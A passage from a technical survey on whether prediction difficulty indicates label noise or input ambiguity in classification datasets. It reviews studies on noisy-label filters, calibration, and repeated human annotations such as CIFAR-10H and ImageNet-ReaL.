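| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear input, reliable label** | A typical 4. The proxy correctly indicates little noise. | A pangolin, when the training set has almost none. The proxy indicates noise that does not exist. |
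| **Ambiguous input or unreliable label** | A smudge whose recorded label matches the prediction. The proxy misses the noise. | A smudge whose recorded label contradicts the prediction. The proxy correctly indicates noise. |

A team may throw away useful data if it mistakes a clear input for a noisy one, or trust bad labels if it misses noise.

### Clear inputs that are hard to predict

The proxy can rank inputs by noise only if excess risk does not change their order. Rare subgroups often violate this condition. Suppose a training set of 1,000 animal photographs includes 20 correctly labelled pangolins and 50 common animals with wrong labels, and a network fails on all 70. If a team deletes the 70 hardest examples as noise, it removes every wrong label and also every pangolin. The retrained network has no pangolins to learn from, so new ones will be at least as hard to classify as before.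 Collecting more pangolin photographs would have solved the problem. Minority classes can have the same problem. If 1% of scans show a disease, a network can reach a low average loss by giving every patient a low probability of disease, and the sick patients then have the highest losses.

The same premise also fails when the model is too simple. When logistic regression fails on the two switches, a team that trusts the proxy will recheck the labels and find no errors, when the remedy is a different type of model.

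Misleading features can make a model confidently wrong about clear inputs. If most training photographs of planes show blue sky and most photographs of birds show branches, a network may learn to identify planes by the sky. It will then classify a bird in flight as a plane. A second annotator would give the photograph the same label, but training on photographs of flying birds and parked planes would help.

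Altered or unfamiliar inputs break the assumption that test inputs resemble training inputs. A white digit on a black background is as legible as a black digit on white, but a network trained only on the second kind may misclassify it. Blur, by contrast, removes information and can make a digit truly ambiguous. A rise in errors on altered images may therefore come from the model, the images or both, and a better camera helps only if the images are part of the cause.

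Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a classifier to distinguish simple from complex passages in several languages. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 on passages from the same collection as the training data and 0.68 on encyclopaedia articles, some in new languages. Many of its most uncertain errors were on unusual sentence structures or on topics missing from the training set, such as health and politics, which suggests that the model lacked experience with such texts. However, the encyclopaedia labels depended on whether a passage came from Wikipedia or from a simpler encyclopaedia for children. A plainly written Wikipedia passage may have counted as complex, so label noise could explain part of the drop.

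### What filters for wrong labels remove

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured how many hard but correctly labelled examples a filter throws away. They started with TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and made some classes harder in three ways:

- **Small classes:** the hardest classes had one sixteenth as many images as the easiest.
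- **Varied classes:** the hardest classes kept their different photographs, while easier classes had fewer photographs and more altered copies of each.
- **Images near a boundary:** small changes moved images towards the point where a well-trained classifier would change its answer, but not past it.

They also replaced labels at random, at rates of up to 40% in the noisiest classes, so that about 20% of all labels were wrong. Final loss rose and confidence fell both as classes became harder and as labels became noisier. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each of three filters removed and the share of the hardest correctly labelled images that it kept. An ideal filter would score 100% on both.

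| Filter | Small classes | Varied classes | Near a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUM, cut at the median | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Loss summed over training | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
| Training accuracy and centroid distance | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

The margin score AUM found most of the wrong labels, but in the dataset with small classes it kept only one in a thousand of the hardest correct images. The median cutoff puts AUM at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison, because it discards half of the data when only a fifth of the labels are wrong, and AUM was originally proposed with a more careful cutoff. But the cutoff does not explain the result, because the filter kept about 60% of all correctly labelled images in each dataset. The images it removed came overwhelmingly from the small classes.

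Forouzesh and Thiran developed the filter in the last row. It measures the distance between an image's features and the average features of all images with the same label, at the point when the network reaches 50% training accuracy. They observed that hard images of one class move closer together during training. Wrongly labelled images don't necessarily do so, because they look different from the rest of their assigned class. The filter combines this distance with how often the network predicted the recorded label during training.

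The new filter protects small classes much better, and a network retrained on its output reached 34.9% test accuracy, compared with 23.9% after filtering by AUM. But the filter missed more than half of the wrong labels in two of the three datasets. For varied classes, summed loss removed more wrong labels and kept slightly more hard images than the new filter did. A method that works for one cause of difficulty may therefore do worse than a simple loss when the cause is different, and a team rarely knows the cause in advance.

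### Different ways to be hard

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used a network's internal layers to look for types of difficulty. They measured prediction depth, the layer at which a network effectively reaches its final answer. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose features were closest to the input's and took a vote among their labels. If the votes after five successive layers are "plane", "plane", "bird", "bird" and "bird", and the network's final answer is "bird", the prediction depth is the third of these layers.

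They trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different random 10% of the images held out. Every image therefore had one average depth for the runs in which the network trained on it and another for the runs in which it did not. Combining the two gives four extremes:

| Depth when held out | Depth when in training | Name | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
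| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The networks' errors on the flying birds are an example of the shared mistakes that ensembles miss. When prediction depth is low, different networks nearly always give the same answer, even if it is wrong, so a team might conclude that the label is wrong instead.

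Two depths describe difficulty better than one score, but they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The "looks like a different class" category includes both mislabelled images and correctly labelled images that resemble another class. The "ambiguous" category includes both damaged images, whose labels may be uncertain, and images of rare birds, whose labels may be clear to an expert.

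For the 100 images that were most "ambiguous unless the label is given", the full network was right 25% of the time, while a vote after an early layer was right 98% of the time. The early layers evidently had enough information to identify most of these images, so the full network's high error rate on them was not due to noise. The 98% overstates how well the early-layer vote could do on new images, because Baldock and colleagues chose the 100 images partly by their depth in training, which depends on the recorded label. This favoured images that early layers already associated with that label.

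### Noisy inputs that are easy to predict

An ambiguous input looks easy when its recorded label matches the prediction. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 smudged digits, each labelled once with a 60% chance of being labelled 4, and a network classifies them all as 4s. About 600 predictions will match the label. A team that rechecks only the errors will examine the other 400 and treat 600 equally ambiguous images as clean. Using difficulty as a proxy for noise assumes that the error rate can be estimated at each input, which a single label doesn't allow. An ambiguous training image can also look easy because the network has memorised its label.

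Mistakes that annotators share are harder to notice. Suppose every annotator of a bird-or-mammal dataset believes that bats are birds. The network learns this rule easily, and its predictions agree with the held-out labels. Under the definition used here, the labels have no aleatoric uncertainty, because η(x) describes this labelling procedure and, for a bat, puts all its probability on "bird". Low difficulty therefore correctly indicates that there is no noise, and the proxy's premises can all hold. The team would be wrong to conclude that the labels are correct because they are consistent. Asking the same annotators again would not reveal the mistake, so the team would need to ask someone who knows that bats are mammals, such as a zoologist.

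If 90% of annotators label bats "bird" and the other 10% label them "mammal", using difficulty to filter out noise can make the dataset worse. A network that learns this label distribution perfectly has a loss of 0.15 bits on a bat labelled "bird" and 3.32 bits on a bat labelled "mammal", so deleting the examples with the highest loss would remove the only correct bat labels.

### What the hardest ImageNet images contain

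Difficulty does help find many wrong labels in practice, especially when many models misclassify the same image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) checked the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images against a careful relabelling and found that 11.1% were wrong. The share was 28% among images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified, and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels misclassified.

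Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, like the cluttered desk that could also be "monitor". If these count as ambiguous, about 87% of the hardest images had some label problem, compared with about 41% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. So failure by many different models is strong evidence of a label problem, much stronger than an error by one model.

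Benchmark builders often make the opposite inference and keep images that models get wrong, assuming that these images are clear but difficult. ImageNet-Hard, for example, contains images that the model CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed views. Guo found that 32% of the benchmark's images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. A human check can exclude many such images. The builders of ImageNet-A also started with a network's errors, but then had people select clear pictures of single objects. An annotator for Guo's study found wrong labels on only about 10% of them.

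Guo's figures also show that many wrong labels are easy to predict. ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of all images, and 28% of those, or 7% of the whole set, had wrong labels. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, ResNet-50's prediction must have matched more than a third of the wrong labels. By a similar calculation, about four fifths of the wrong labels were matched by at least one of the 66 classifiers. This many matches would be almost impossible if the wrong labels were random choices among 1,000 classes. The classifiers probably learned some of the same mistakes from the training labels. Some of the "wrong" labels may also be defensible, because two independent relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

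Finding a wrong label is also different from measuring noise. If annotators mislabel 5% of clear 4s, even a model that predicts the true label probabilities has a loss of 4.32 bits on each mislabelled 4, far above the label entropy of 0.29 bits.

### Using an intervention to separate the causes

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate rare examples from noisy ones by changing the training and observing which examples improved. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% typical examples, 20% atypical examples and 20% examples with randomly shuffled labels. They defined "atypical" in two ways. Under the first definition, atypical images appeared once in the training set and typical ones twice. Under the second, atypical images were the 20% with the lowest consistency scores, meaning that models trained without them rarely predicted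 their labels.

They trained a network for 60 epochs and ranked the examples by the probability it gave to the recorded label. They compared three forms of training:

- **No augmentation:** the network saw the same images in every epoch.
- **Standard augmentation:** it saw randomly flipped and cropped versions of all the images.
- **Targeted augmentation:** after three epochs of augmenting everything, only the 20% of examples with the lowest probabilities were flipped and cropped in each epoch.

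Without augmentation, the atypical and noisy examples overlapped increasingly during training, until their probabilities were equally low. Standard augmentation separated them much better, because the atypical examples rose in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom. Late in training the noisy examples began to rise too, which D'souza and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Targeted augmentation kept the two groups separate throughout training.

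An intervention can help separate excess risk from Bayes risk, which a single score cannot do. If we change the training but not the images or the labelling procedure, only the excess risk can change, so the Bayes risk cancels when we subtract the new expected loss from the old one. Suppose pangolins and smudges both have an expected loss of 1 bit on held-out data. After the team adds 200 labelled examples of each, the loss on pangolins falls to 0.1 bits and the loss on smudges stays at 1 bit. At least 0.9 bits of the original loss on pangolins was therefore excess risk.

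A fall in held-out loss shows that some uncertainty was reducible, but the lack of improvement on the smudges is weaker evidence and does not show that the remaining uncertainty is noise. The extra data may have been the wrong kind, as in Young's example, where labels at one input give no information about another. Similarly, flipping and cropping a photograph of a sitting bird never shows what the bird looks like in flight. More data also cannot help a model that is too simple to represent the pattern.

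Targeted augmentation may also cause part of the separation in the experiment. Once the network has learned the atypical examples, the lowest 20% consists mostly of noisy ones. Augmentation then alters mainly the noisy images, which makes their labels harder to memorise and keeps them in the lowest 20%. D'souza and colleagues also augmented a share of examples equal to the share with shuffled labels, which a team with real data would not know.

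The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. The same type of network reached 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on CIFAR-100 when trained on unmodified data.

| Dataset and meaning of "atypical" | No augmentation | Standard | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, appears once | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, low consistency score | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, appears once | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
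| CIFAR-100, low consistency score | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

Targeted augmentation separated the groups best on both datasets but gave the best accuracy only on CIFAR-10. The experiment is good evidence that rare and randomly labelled examples respond differently to extra information. It is weaker evidence about real datasets, where annotators seldom choose labels at random and rare examples differ from common ones in more than frequency.

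### Realistic wrong labels are harder to find

In their 2024 benchmark of 13 measures, Seedat and colleagues examined how much the kind of difficulty matters. They created eight types of hard example, mainly in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran more than 14,000 combinations of measure, dataset, network and other settings. Some examples received random wrong labels, and others received plausible ones, such as "7" for a 1 or "truck" for a car. Others kept their labels but were cropped unusually, had noise added, or contained content from an unrelated dataset.

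The measures found random wrong labels and unrelated images much more easily than plausible wrong labels and unusual crops. This makes sense because a network that already confuses cars with trucks will readily learn "truck" as the label for a car. Most measures also did worse as the share of hard examples grew. The best general-purpose measures followed the network's probabilities or margins during training, as Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM do.

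Of 18 measures that Seedat and colleagues surveyed, only one had previously been tested quantitatively on wrong labels that depend on the individual example, and none had been tested this way on rare but valid examples. Their own benchmark mostly introduces one type of difficulty at a time and tests whether a measure can distinguish hard examples from ordinary ones. A measure that gives mislabeled and unusually cropped images the same high score can therefore do well on the test for each, even though it can't tell the two apart.

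### Following the label through training

Several methods from 2026 try to separate wrong labels from hard examples by using more of the training record. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show one correctly labelled mole and another mislabelled as melanoma whose softmax entropies follow nearly the same curve during training. Entropy does not depend on the recorded label, so they use the label to give it a sign. Their score, the signed entropy integral, sums the entropy over epochs, counting it as positive when the network predicts the recorded label and negative when it does not.

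For example, suppose a hard image and a mislabelled image both have entropies of 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 bits over four epochs. If the network disagrees with the hard image's label only in the first epoch, that image's score is −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.0. If it disagrees with the mislabelled image's label in every epoch, that image's score is −4.0.

Li and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on medical images, including in tests where the wrong labels matched the classes a trained network confuses. The method works because the network eventually learns the hard image. A correctly labelled bat that the network classifies as a bird in every epoch would also score −4.0. The score can also miss obvious labelling mistakes. If the network gives a 99% probability to a class other than the recorded one, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so even disagreement in every epoch adds little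 to the score. Li and colleagues found that mislabelled images usually kept a high entropy, so such misses may be rare in their data.

*Beyond Loss Values* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to train on, uses the shape of the loss curve instead. On a version of CIFAR-100 with real annotation errors, hard but correctly labelled examples and mislabelled ones had nearly indistinguishable losses at first. The losses of the hard examples then fell steadily, in line with a reference curve, while those of the mislabelled ones moved erratically. Like the signed entropy integral, this helps only with examples that are hard at first and that the network later learns, so it doesn't help with a subgroup too rare to learn.

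### What calibration can correct

Poor calibration can make a whole class look mislabelled. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, studied four detectors that use a model's predictions to score how far to trust each label. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of spam to a group of messages, although 60% of them are spam. A detector that scores each label by its predicted probability gives every "spam" label 0.3 and every "legitimate" label 0.7. Calibration changes these scores to 0.6 and 0.4, so the "legitimate" labels now look more suspicious than the "spam" labels.

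They tested this on 19 text and tabular datasets whose labels came from simple rules, such as treating a review that contains "pleasant" as positive. Without calibration, the detectors removed examples from minority classes faster than other examples. With calibration, they removed both at about the same rate. In a collection of text messages, the five labels that uncalibrated AUM ranked as least reliable were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the lowest-ranked examples included two spam messages that the rules had labeled as legitimate.

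Calibrating any of the four detectors significantly lowered the test loss of classifiers retrained on the filtered data. The gain depended on clean calibration labels, although a few dozen were enough to help. When the calibration labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, calibration was about as likely to worsen results as to improve them.

Calibration mainly corrects differences between classes. For a single two-class model, the methods that Chibane and colleagues used never reverse the order of two probabilities. If an unusual but genuine spam message has a lower probability of spam than a legitimate message mislabelled as spam, calibration cannot rank the genuine one above the mislabelled one. It also can't separate subgroups that receive the same probability, a problem that Perez-Lebel and colleagues described as grouping loss. Removing the same share of examples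 from each class makes sense only if the classes have similar shares of wrong labels.

### When removing hard examples still helps

A filter can improve a classifier even if it removes some correct examples. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that wrong labels often hurt more than the lost data would have helped. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports that its filter sometimes removes ambiguous but correctly labelled examples, and that retraining can still help because the remaining classes are easier to separate. The filter found the errors almost perfectly where clean and mislabelled examples already had distinct features, as on MNIST, even when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

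However, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on rare groups falls. Suppose pangolins make up 2% of the test photographs. Before filtering, a network correctly classifies 90% of the other animals and 30% of the pangolins, for an overall accuracy of 88.8%. After a filter removes the hardest training examples, the network correctly classifies 92% of the other animals and none of the pangolins. Overall accuracy rises to 90.2%, so a team looking only at this figure would conclude that the deleted examples were noise.

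## Do repeated human labels confirm that hard inputs are ambiguous?

When a classifier fails on an image, the cause may be the image, its label or the classifier. Labels from several people provide evidence about the image's ambiguity that does not depend on a classifier. If people disagree about the images that classifiers get wrong and agree about the rest, prediction difficulty is a good proxy for ambiguity.

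Gala points out in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* that an aleatoric estimate should be high for an ambiguous image even if the model classifies it correctly. Nobody observes the true label distribution η(x), so Gala regards labels from many annotators on each test image as the best available substitute.

### What ten labels reveal about one image

Suppose ten people independently label the smudged digit, and six choose "4" and four choose "9". The estimate of η(x) is 60/40, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of "4" runs from about 31% to 83%, so ten labels are too few to establish that "4" is the more likely class. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 92 labels.

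Ten votes also make an image look slightly less ambiguous than it is, on average. If η(x) is 60/40, its entropy is 0.97 bits, but the entropy of ten votes averages 0.89 bits. Ranking images by ambiguity is easier than measuring their ambiguity, but still unreliable. With ten labels each, an 80/20 image looks more ambiguous than a 60/40 image 11% of the time, and the two tie 14% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would therefore have a correlation below 1 with human votes.

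Unanimity depends heavily on the number of annotators. If each annotator has a 5% chance of mislabelling a clear 4, ten annotators will agree on 60% of clear 4s, but 51 annotators will agree on only 7%.

### CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL

CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues introduced in 2019, has about 51 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. For an image that people split 60/40 between two classes, 51 labels reduce the standard error of the estimated split to about 7 percentage points. The 50,000 training images still have one label each.

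ImageNet-ReaL (2020) relabels ImageNet's validation images and allows several correct labels per image. Mucsányi and colleagues turned the annotators' answers into a distribution over classes, compared its entropy with a model's uncertainty estimate, and found correlations of about 0.4.

This entropy can be above zero even when all annotators agree. Suppose they all say that a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor. Dividing the probability equally between the two labels gives an entropy of 1 bit. This entropy is aleatoric uncertainty if the dataset records one of the two labels at random, but not if it records both.

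The distribution of annotators' votes on an image also depends on the question they are asked. Gala cites a 2020 study of ImageNet in which people answered differently when they had to pick the images that show a given class than when they had to pick the class that fits a given image.

### Eight classifiers compared with human votes

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether classifiers are uncertain about the images that people disagree about. They used CIFAR-10H and the face photographs of FER+, which has 3,572 test images with up to ten votes each on which of eight emotions the face shows. They fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families on CIFAR-10's single labels or on the majority label for each FER+ face.

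Their measure of human disagreement was the entropy of the votes. They compared it with four measures of model uncertainty:

- **Confidence:** the highest class probability in a model's softmax output.
- **Softmax entropy:** the entropy of that output.
- **Label disagreement:** the entropy of the classes that the eight models predict.
- **Divergence:** the entropy of the models' average prediction minus their average entropy. This is the mutual information that ensembles use as an epistemic estimate.

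The table gives rank correlations with human disagreement. Confidence gave almost the same results as softmax entropy, with the sign reversed.

| Measure | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one model | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Softmax entropy, average of eight models | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Label disagreement between models | 0.32 | 0.42 |

If the scores have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 mean that a model puts 58% to 69% of image pairs in the same order as the human votes.

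Singh and Pakrashi are most concerned about images on which all eight models predicted the same class but the annotators disagreed. These made up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. The models' shared prediction was wrong for only 8 of the 5,044 such images in CIFAR-10H, so a team that looked for annotator disagreement only among the models' errors would miss nearly all of them.

The 50.4% figure overstates the problem, because one dissenting vote out of 51 counts as disagreement. If no image were ambiguous and every annotator mislabeled a random 2% of images, all 51 annotators would agree on 36% of them. The CIFAR-10H annotators agreed on 35.7%. Their mistakes were not purely random, since divided votes usually involved similar classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. But the average entropy of an image's labels was only about 0.25 bits, roughly what two dissenting votes out of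 51 would produce.

Models can also agree on an ambiguous input without having failed. Eight perfect models would all give the smudge a 60% chance of being a 4, so they would all predict "4" and their divergence would be zero. Only their softmax entropy would show the ambiguity. The correlations for softmax entropy are therefore the fairest test of the models, but they are still weak to moderate.

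A confidence threshold did little to exclude ambiguous images. The models' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H images, and human disagreement on them was only about a quarter lower than on the whole set.

Difficulty predicted annotator disagreement better for classes than for single images. Annotators disagreed most about contempt, disgust and fear in FER+ and about deer and cats in CIFAR-10H, and ranking the classes by the models' disagreement gave the same order. In FER+, rarity may explain part of the match, because those three emotions are the rarest in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so its results are better evidence that the same classes are hard for people and models. A team could use difficulty to decide which class definitions to review, but not which images within a class to relabel.

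Singh and Pakrashi attribute the weak correlations to training on single labels, which they say give a model no signal about ambiguity. But single labels drawn at random from η(x) do reveal ambiguity across many similar images. Majority labels can remove that information, since a face with six votes out of ten for "fear" gets the same label as a face with ten. Yet the correlations were higher on FER+, where the models trained on majority labels. FER+ also has about three times as much disagreement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. Singh and Pakrashi sensibly advise checking an uncertainty score against images with several human labels each before using it to make decisions.

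### Ambiguity made by a network

Repeated labels are expensive, so some researchers generate ambiguous images instead. Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST by blending a generative network's internal representations of two digits and turning the blend into an image. They took the label probabilities from the softmax output of an existing MNIST classifier.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel about 2,500 of these images and 3,000 ordinary MNIST digits. For each image, annotators marked each of the ten digits "yes", "no" or "unsure". Each image had about six annotators on average.

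| | Ambiguous-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images that drew disagreement | 80.5% | 39.6% |
| Images whose majority label changed | about 33% | about 3% |

Pavlovic and colleagues used Data Maps to select a mixture of easy, ambiguous and hard images, so these figures don't describe the full datasets. Labelers would probably disagree much less on a random sample of MNIST.

The 80% is what we would expect from a set of ambiguous images. The 33% is more worrying, although chance explains some of it. Even if the generated probabilities were exactly right, a majority of six annotators would choose the less likely class for 18% of images with a 60/40 split between two classes.

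When all the annotators agreed on an image, LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched their label 78% of the time after training on the synthetic labels, compared with 96% after training on human votes. The test set had fewer than 100 such images, but chance can't explain the difference because it is large and the figures are averages over six runs.

If a test generates ambiguity by drawing labels at random from known probabilities, those probabilities are η(x), and the test can validly measure how well a method recovers them. But here the probabilities came from a classifier's softmax output, so a method can do well by reproducing another network's uncertainty. Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the method would recognise images that people find ambiguous.

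The ordinary MNIST digits are a more direct test of difficulty. After training on the original labels, LeNet misclassified 6% of the digits that annotators agreed on and 26% of those they disagreed on. About three quarters of its errors were on disputed digits, although these made up less than half of the test set. An error was therefore evidence of ambiguity, but LeNet still classified most of the disputed digits correctly.

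Pavlovic and colleagues also compared human uncertainty with Data Maps confidence, averaged over the last five epochs. For three networks trained on MNIST with majority labels, the rank correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was between −0.34 and −0.47. Confidence thus tended to be lower when more annotators were unsure, but the relationship was only moderate. It may be weaker for ordinary digits, because the selection deliberately included many extreme cases. When the networks were trained on the vote distributions instead, the correlation strengthened to between −0.62 and −0.71.

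Readers' votes may also measure the wrong distribution for MNIST, whose original labels record what the writer meant. If 60% of the people who write a certain shape mean a 7, a classifier trained on writers' labels should give "7" a probability of 60%. If 90% of readers see that shape as a 1, comparing the classifier with their votes would make its correct prediction look wrong.

### Learning from disagreement labels

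A model can also learn to predict disagreement directly. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues tested this mainly on restaurant reviews in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether the food or service was good, then uses them to predict the overall rating. Theirs has five prediction heads, small networks that each predict the concepts. The variance between the heads' predictions is the epistemic estimate, and a separate output trained on annotators' labels gives the aleatoric estimate.

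They then replaced this training signal with alternatives that need no disagreement labels and measured the rank correlation between each aleatoric estimate and the annotators' uncertainty.

| Source of the aleatoric estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Output trained on disagreement labels | 0.785 |
| Learned noise term | 0.523 |
| Entropy-based signal | 0.412 |
| Proxy alone | 0.356 |

The proxy was disagreement among the model's own heads, not prediction difficulty, so the 0.356 figure shows that an epistemic estimate is a poor substitute for human labels. The learned noise term is closer to a difficulty score because its loss, which has the same form as Kendall and Gal's, raises the variance where predictions fail. Its correlation of 0.523 is therefore a better indication of how well difficulty can work as a proxy on these reviews.

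Mukherjee and colleagues also used "annotator disagreement" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for each concept. "Unknown" made up 52% of all answers. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may answer "unknown" to whether the restaurant was quiet, and the review then gets the highest possible disagreement score even though they all agree. The correlation was highest for noise level (0.83), which also had the most "unknown" answers. The model evidently learned to recognise when a review lacks information, which is one source of aleatoric uncertainty. This may be easier than predicting when opinions will differ. With the same type of language model, training on disagreement labels gave correlations of only 0.445 for hate speech and 0.198 for emotions.

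In the same experiments, ambiguous reviews were easier to classify. Mukherjee and colleagues split the reviews at the median of each estimate and measured the model's accuracy in predicting overall sentiment.

| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low epistemic estimate** | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| **High epistemic estimate** | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The one-word review "Disappointing" leaves unclear whether the food or the service was bad, but its overall sentiment is obvious. A review that praises the food and condemns the service is clear about both, but its overall sentiment is hard to judge. The ambiguity concerns the food and service labels, while the difficulty concerns the overall sentiment label. The result therefore doesn't refute the proxy for a single label, but it does show that a team must measure ambiguity and difficulty on the same question.

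### Annotators differ too

Critics object that human disagreement is not pure aleatoric uncertainty either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a human label as a measurement and divides its variation into four parts: the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, the annotator's interpretation of that item, and momentary lapses, such as those due to fatigue.

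They applied this framework to 500 items, each a pair of sentences. Four people decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation was valid, without knowing whose it was. Of the variance in these verdicts that the statistical model attributed to items or people, 49% came from differences in how strict the judges were, 40% from the items, 10% from particular pairings of judge and labeller, and 1% from the labellers.

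Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people matter more in this task than item difficulty. That conclusion depends on how they define an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance they could trace. Their four annotators are also too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general. They accept that assuming one shared truth may be reasonable for recognising objects or digits, the tasks in CIFAR-10H and MNIST.

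*Data Annotation as Measurement* gives a more practical version of the objection. From 132 publications and ten interviews, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, identify five sources of labelling problems:

- An annotator does not follow the instructions.
- The instructions are unclear.
- The input contains too little information.
- The answer depends on personal values or beliefs.
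- The annotator is not the kind of person whose judgement the project needs.

Of these causes of annotator disagreement, only a lack of information is a property of the input alone. A sharper photograph won't resolve disagreement caused by unclear instructions. Harvey and colleagues also warn that agreement does not make labels valid, as when every annotator believes that bats are birds.

The best reply is that η(x) describes a fixed labelling procedure, including the choice of annotator, so the smudge's recorded label is a 60/40 draw regardless of why annotators disagree. This justifies using votes to test predictions of the recorded label, but not concluding that the image itself is ambiguous.

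Asking the same people again can help separate these explanations. Suppose every annotator is unsure about the smudge and has a 60% chance of answering "4" each time. If they don't remember their first answers, 48% will give a different answer the second time. If instead 60% of annotators always read the shape as a 4 and 40% always read it as a 9, nobody will change their answer. Both cases produce the same 60/40 split, but the annotators find the image hard to read only in the first. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey that found this check in only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers.

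### What two labels per input can establish

As with the X-rays labelled by two doctors, a second label per input can reveal how much of a model's uncertainty is noise across a group of images. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict one person's label for an input, then predict another person's label given the first. If the model already predicts η(x) correctly, seeing the first label can't improve its second prediction, because the two labels are independent draws from η(x).

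Suppose a model gives every photograph in a group an 80% chance of being labelled "bird" and a 20% chance of being labelled "mammal". If every photograph really has that label distribution, one that has received a "mammal" label still has a 20% chance of receiving another. If the group is instead 80% clear birds and 20% clear bats, that chance is 100%. The variance of the true "mammal" probability within the group is the chance that two labels for the same photograph are both "mammal" minus the square of the chance that one is. It is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 for the ambiguous photographs and 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 for the mixture of birds and bats.

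*Experts Don't Cheat* proves that ordinary calibration on pairs of labels is equivalent to second-order calibration, meaning the model correctly describes how η(x) varies among the inputs it treats alike. Such a model gives confidence intervals for the true probabilities without assumptions about their form. For example, if a first "mammal" label raises the chance of a second from 20% to 25%, the true "mammal" probability has variance 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.01. At least three quarters of the photographs then have a true probability below 40%, by Chebyshev's inequality.

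This does not contradict the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, because pairs measure the real variation in η(x) across a group of images, not a second-order distribution for one image.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels with higher-order calibration, which guarantees that the aleatoric estimate is correct on average across inputs that share a prediction. They also define a weaker version for k labels per input. A team can achieve this version during training or by adjusting a finished model.

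Two independent labels per input are enough to divide a model's average Brier score into noise and excess risk, but not to determine the average entropy. Suppose a model predicts 50/50 for a large group of photographs, and the two labels differ on 20% of them. The average Brier score is 0.5, of which 0.2 is noise and 0.3 is excess risk. The labels would differ equally often if 40% of the photographs were 50/50 and the rest were clear, which gives an average entropy of 0.40 bits, or if every photograph were about 89/11 in favour of one class or the other, which gives 0.51 bits. Four labels per photograph would distinguish these cases, because the votes would split two against two on 15% of the photographs in the first case and 6% in the second.

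These methods need labels that are independent given the image. If one person supplies both labels, their habits affect both. For example, if each person always read the smudge the same way, their two labels would always match and the noise would appear to be zero. Using two people chosen at random avoids this.

The number of possible label pairs also grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes have 100 ordered pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a million, and the data that Ahdritz and colleagues need for their guarantee grows in the same way. They leave open how to divide a fixed number of labels between second labels and new images. With 20,000 labels, a team could label 20,000 images once, which would usually train a better classifier, or 10,000 images twice, which would let the team estimate how much of the classifier's remaining error is noise.
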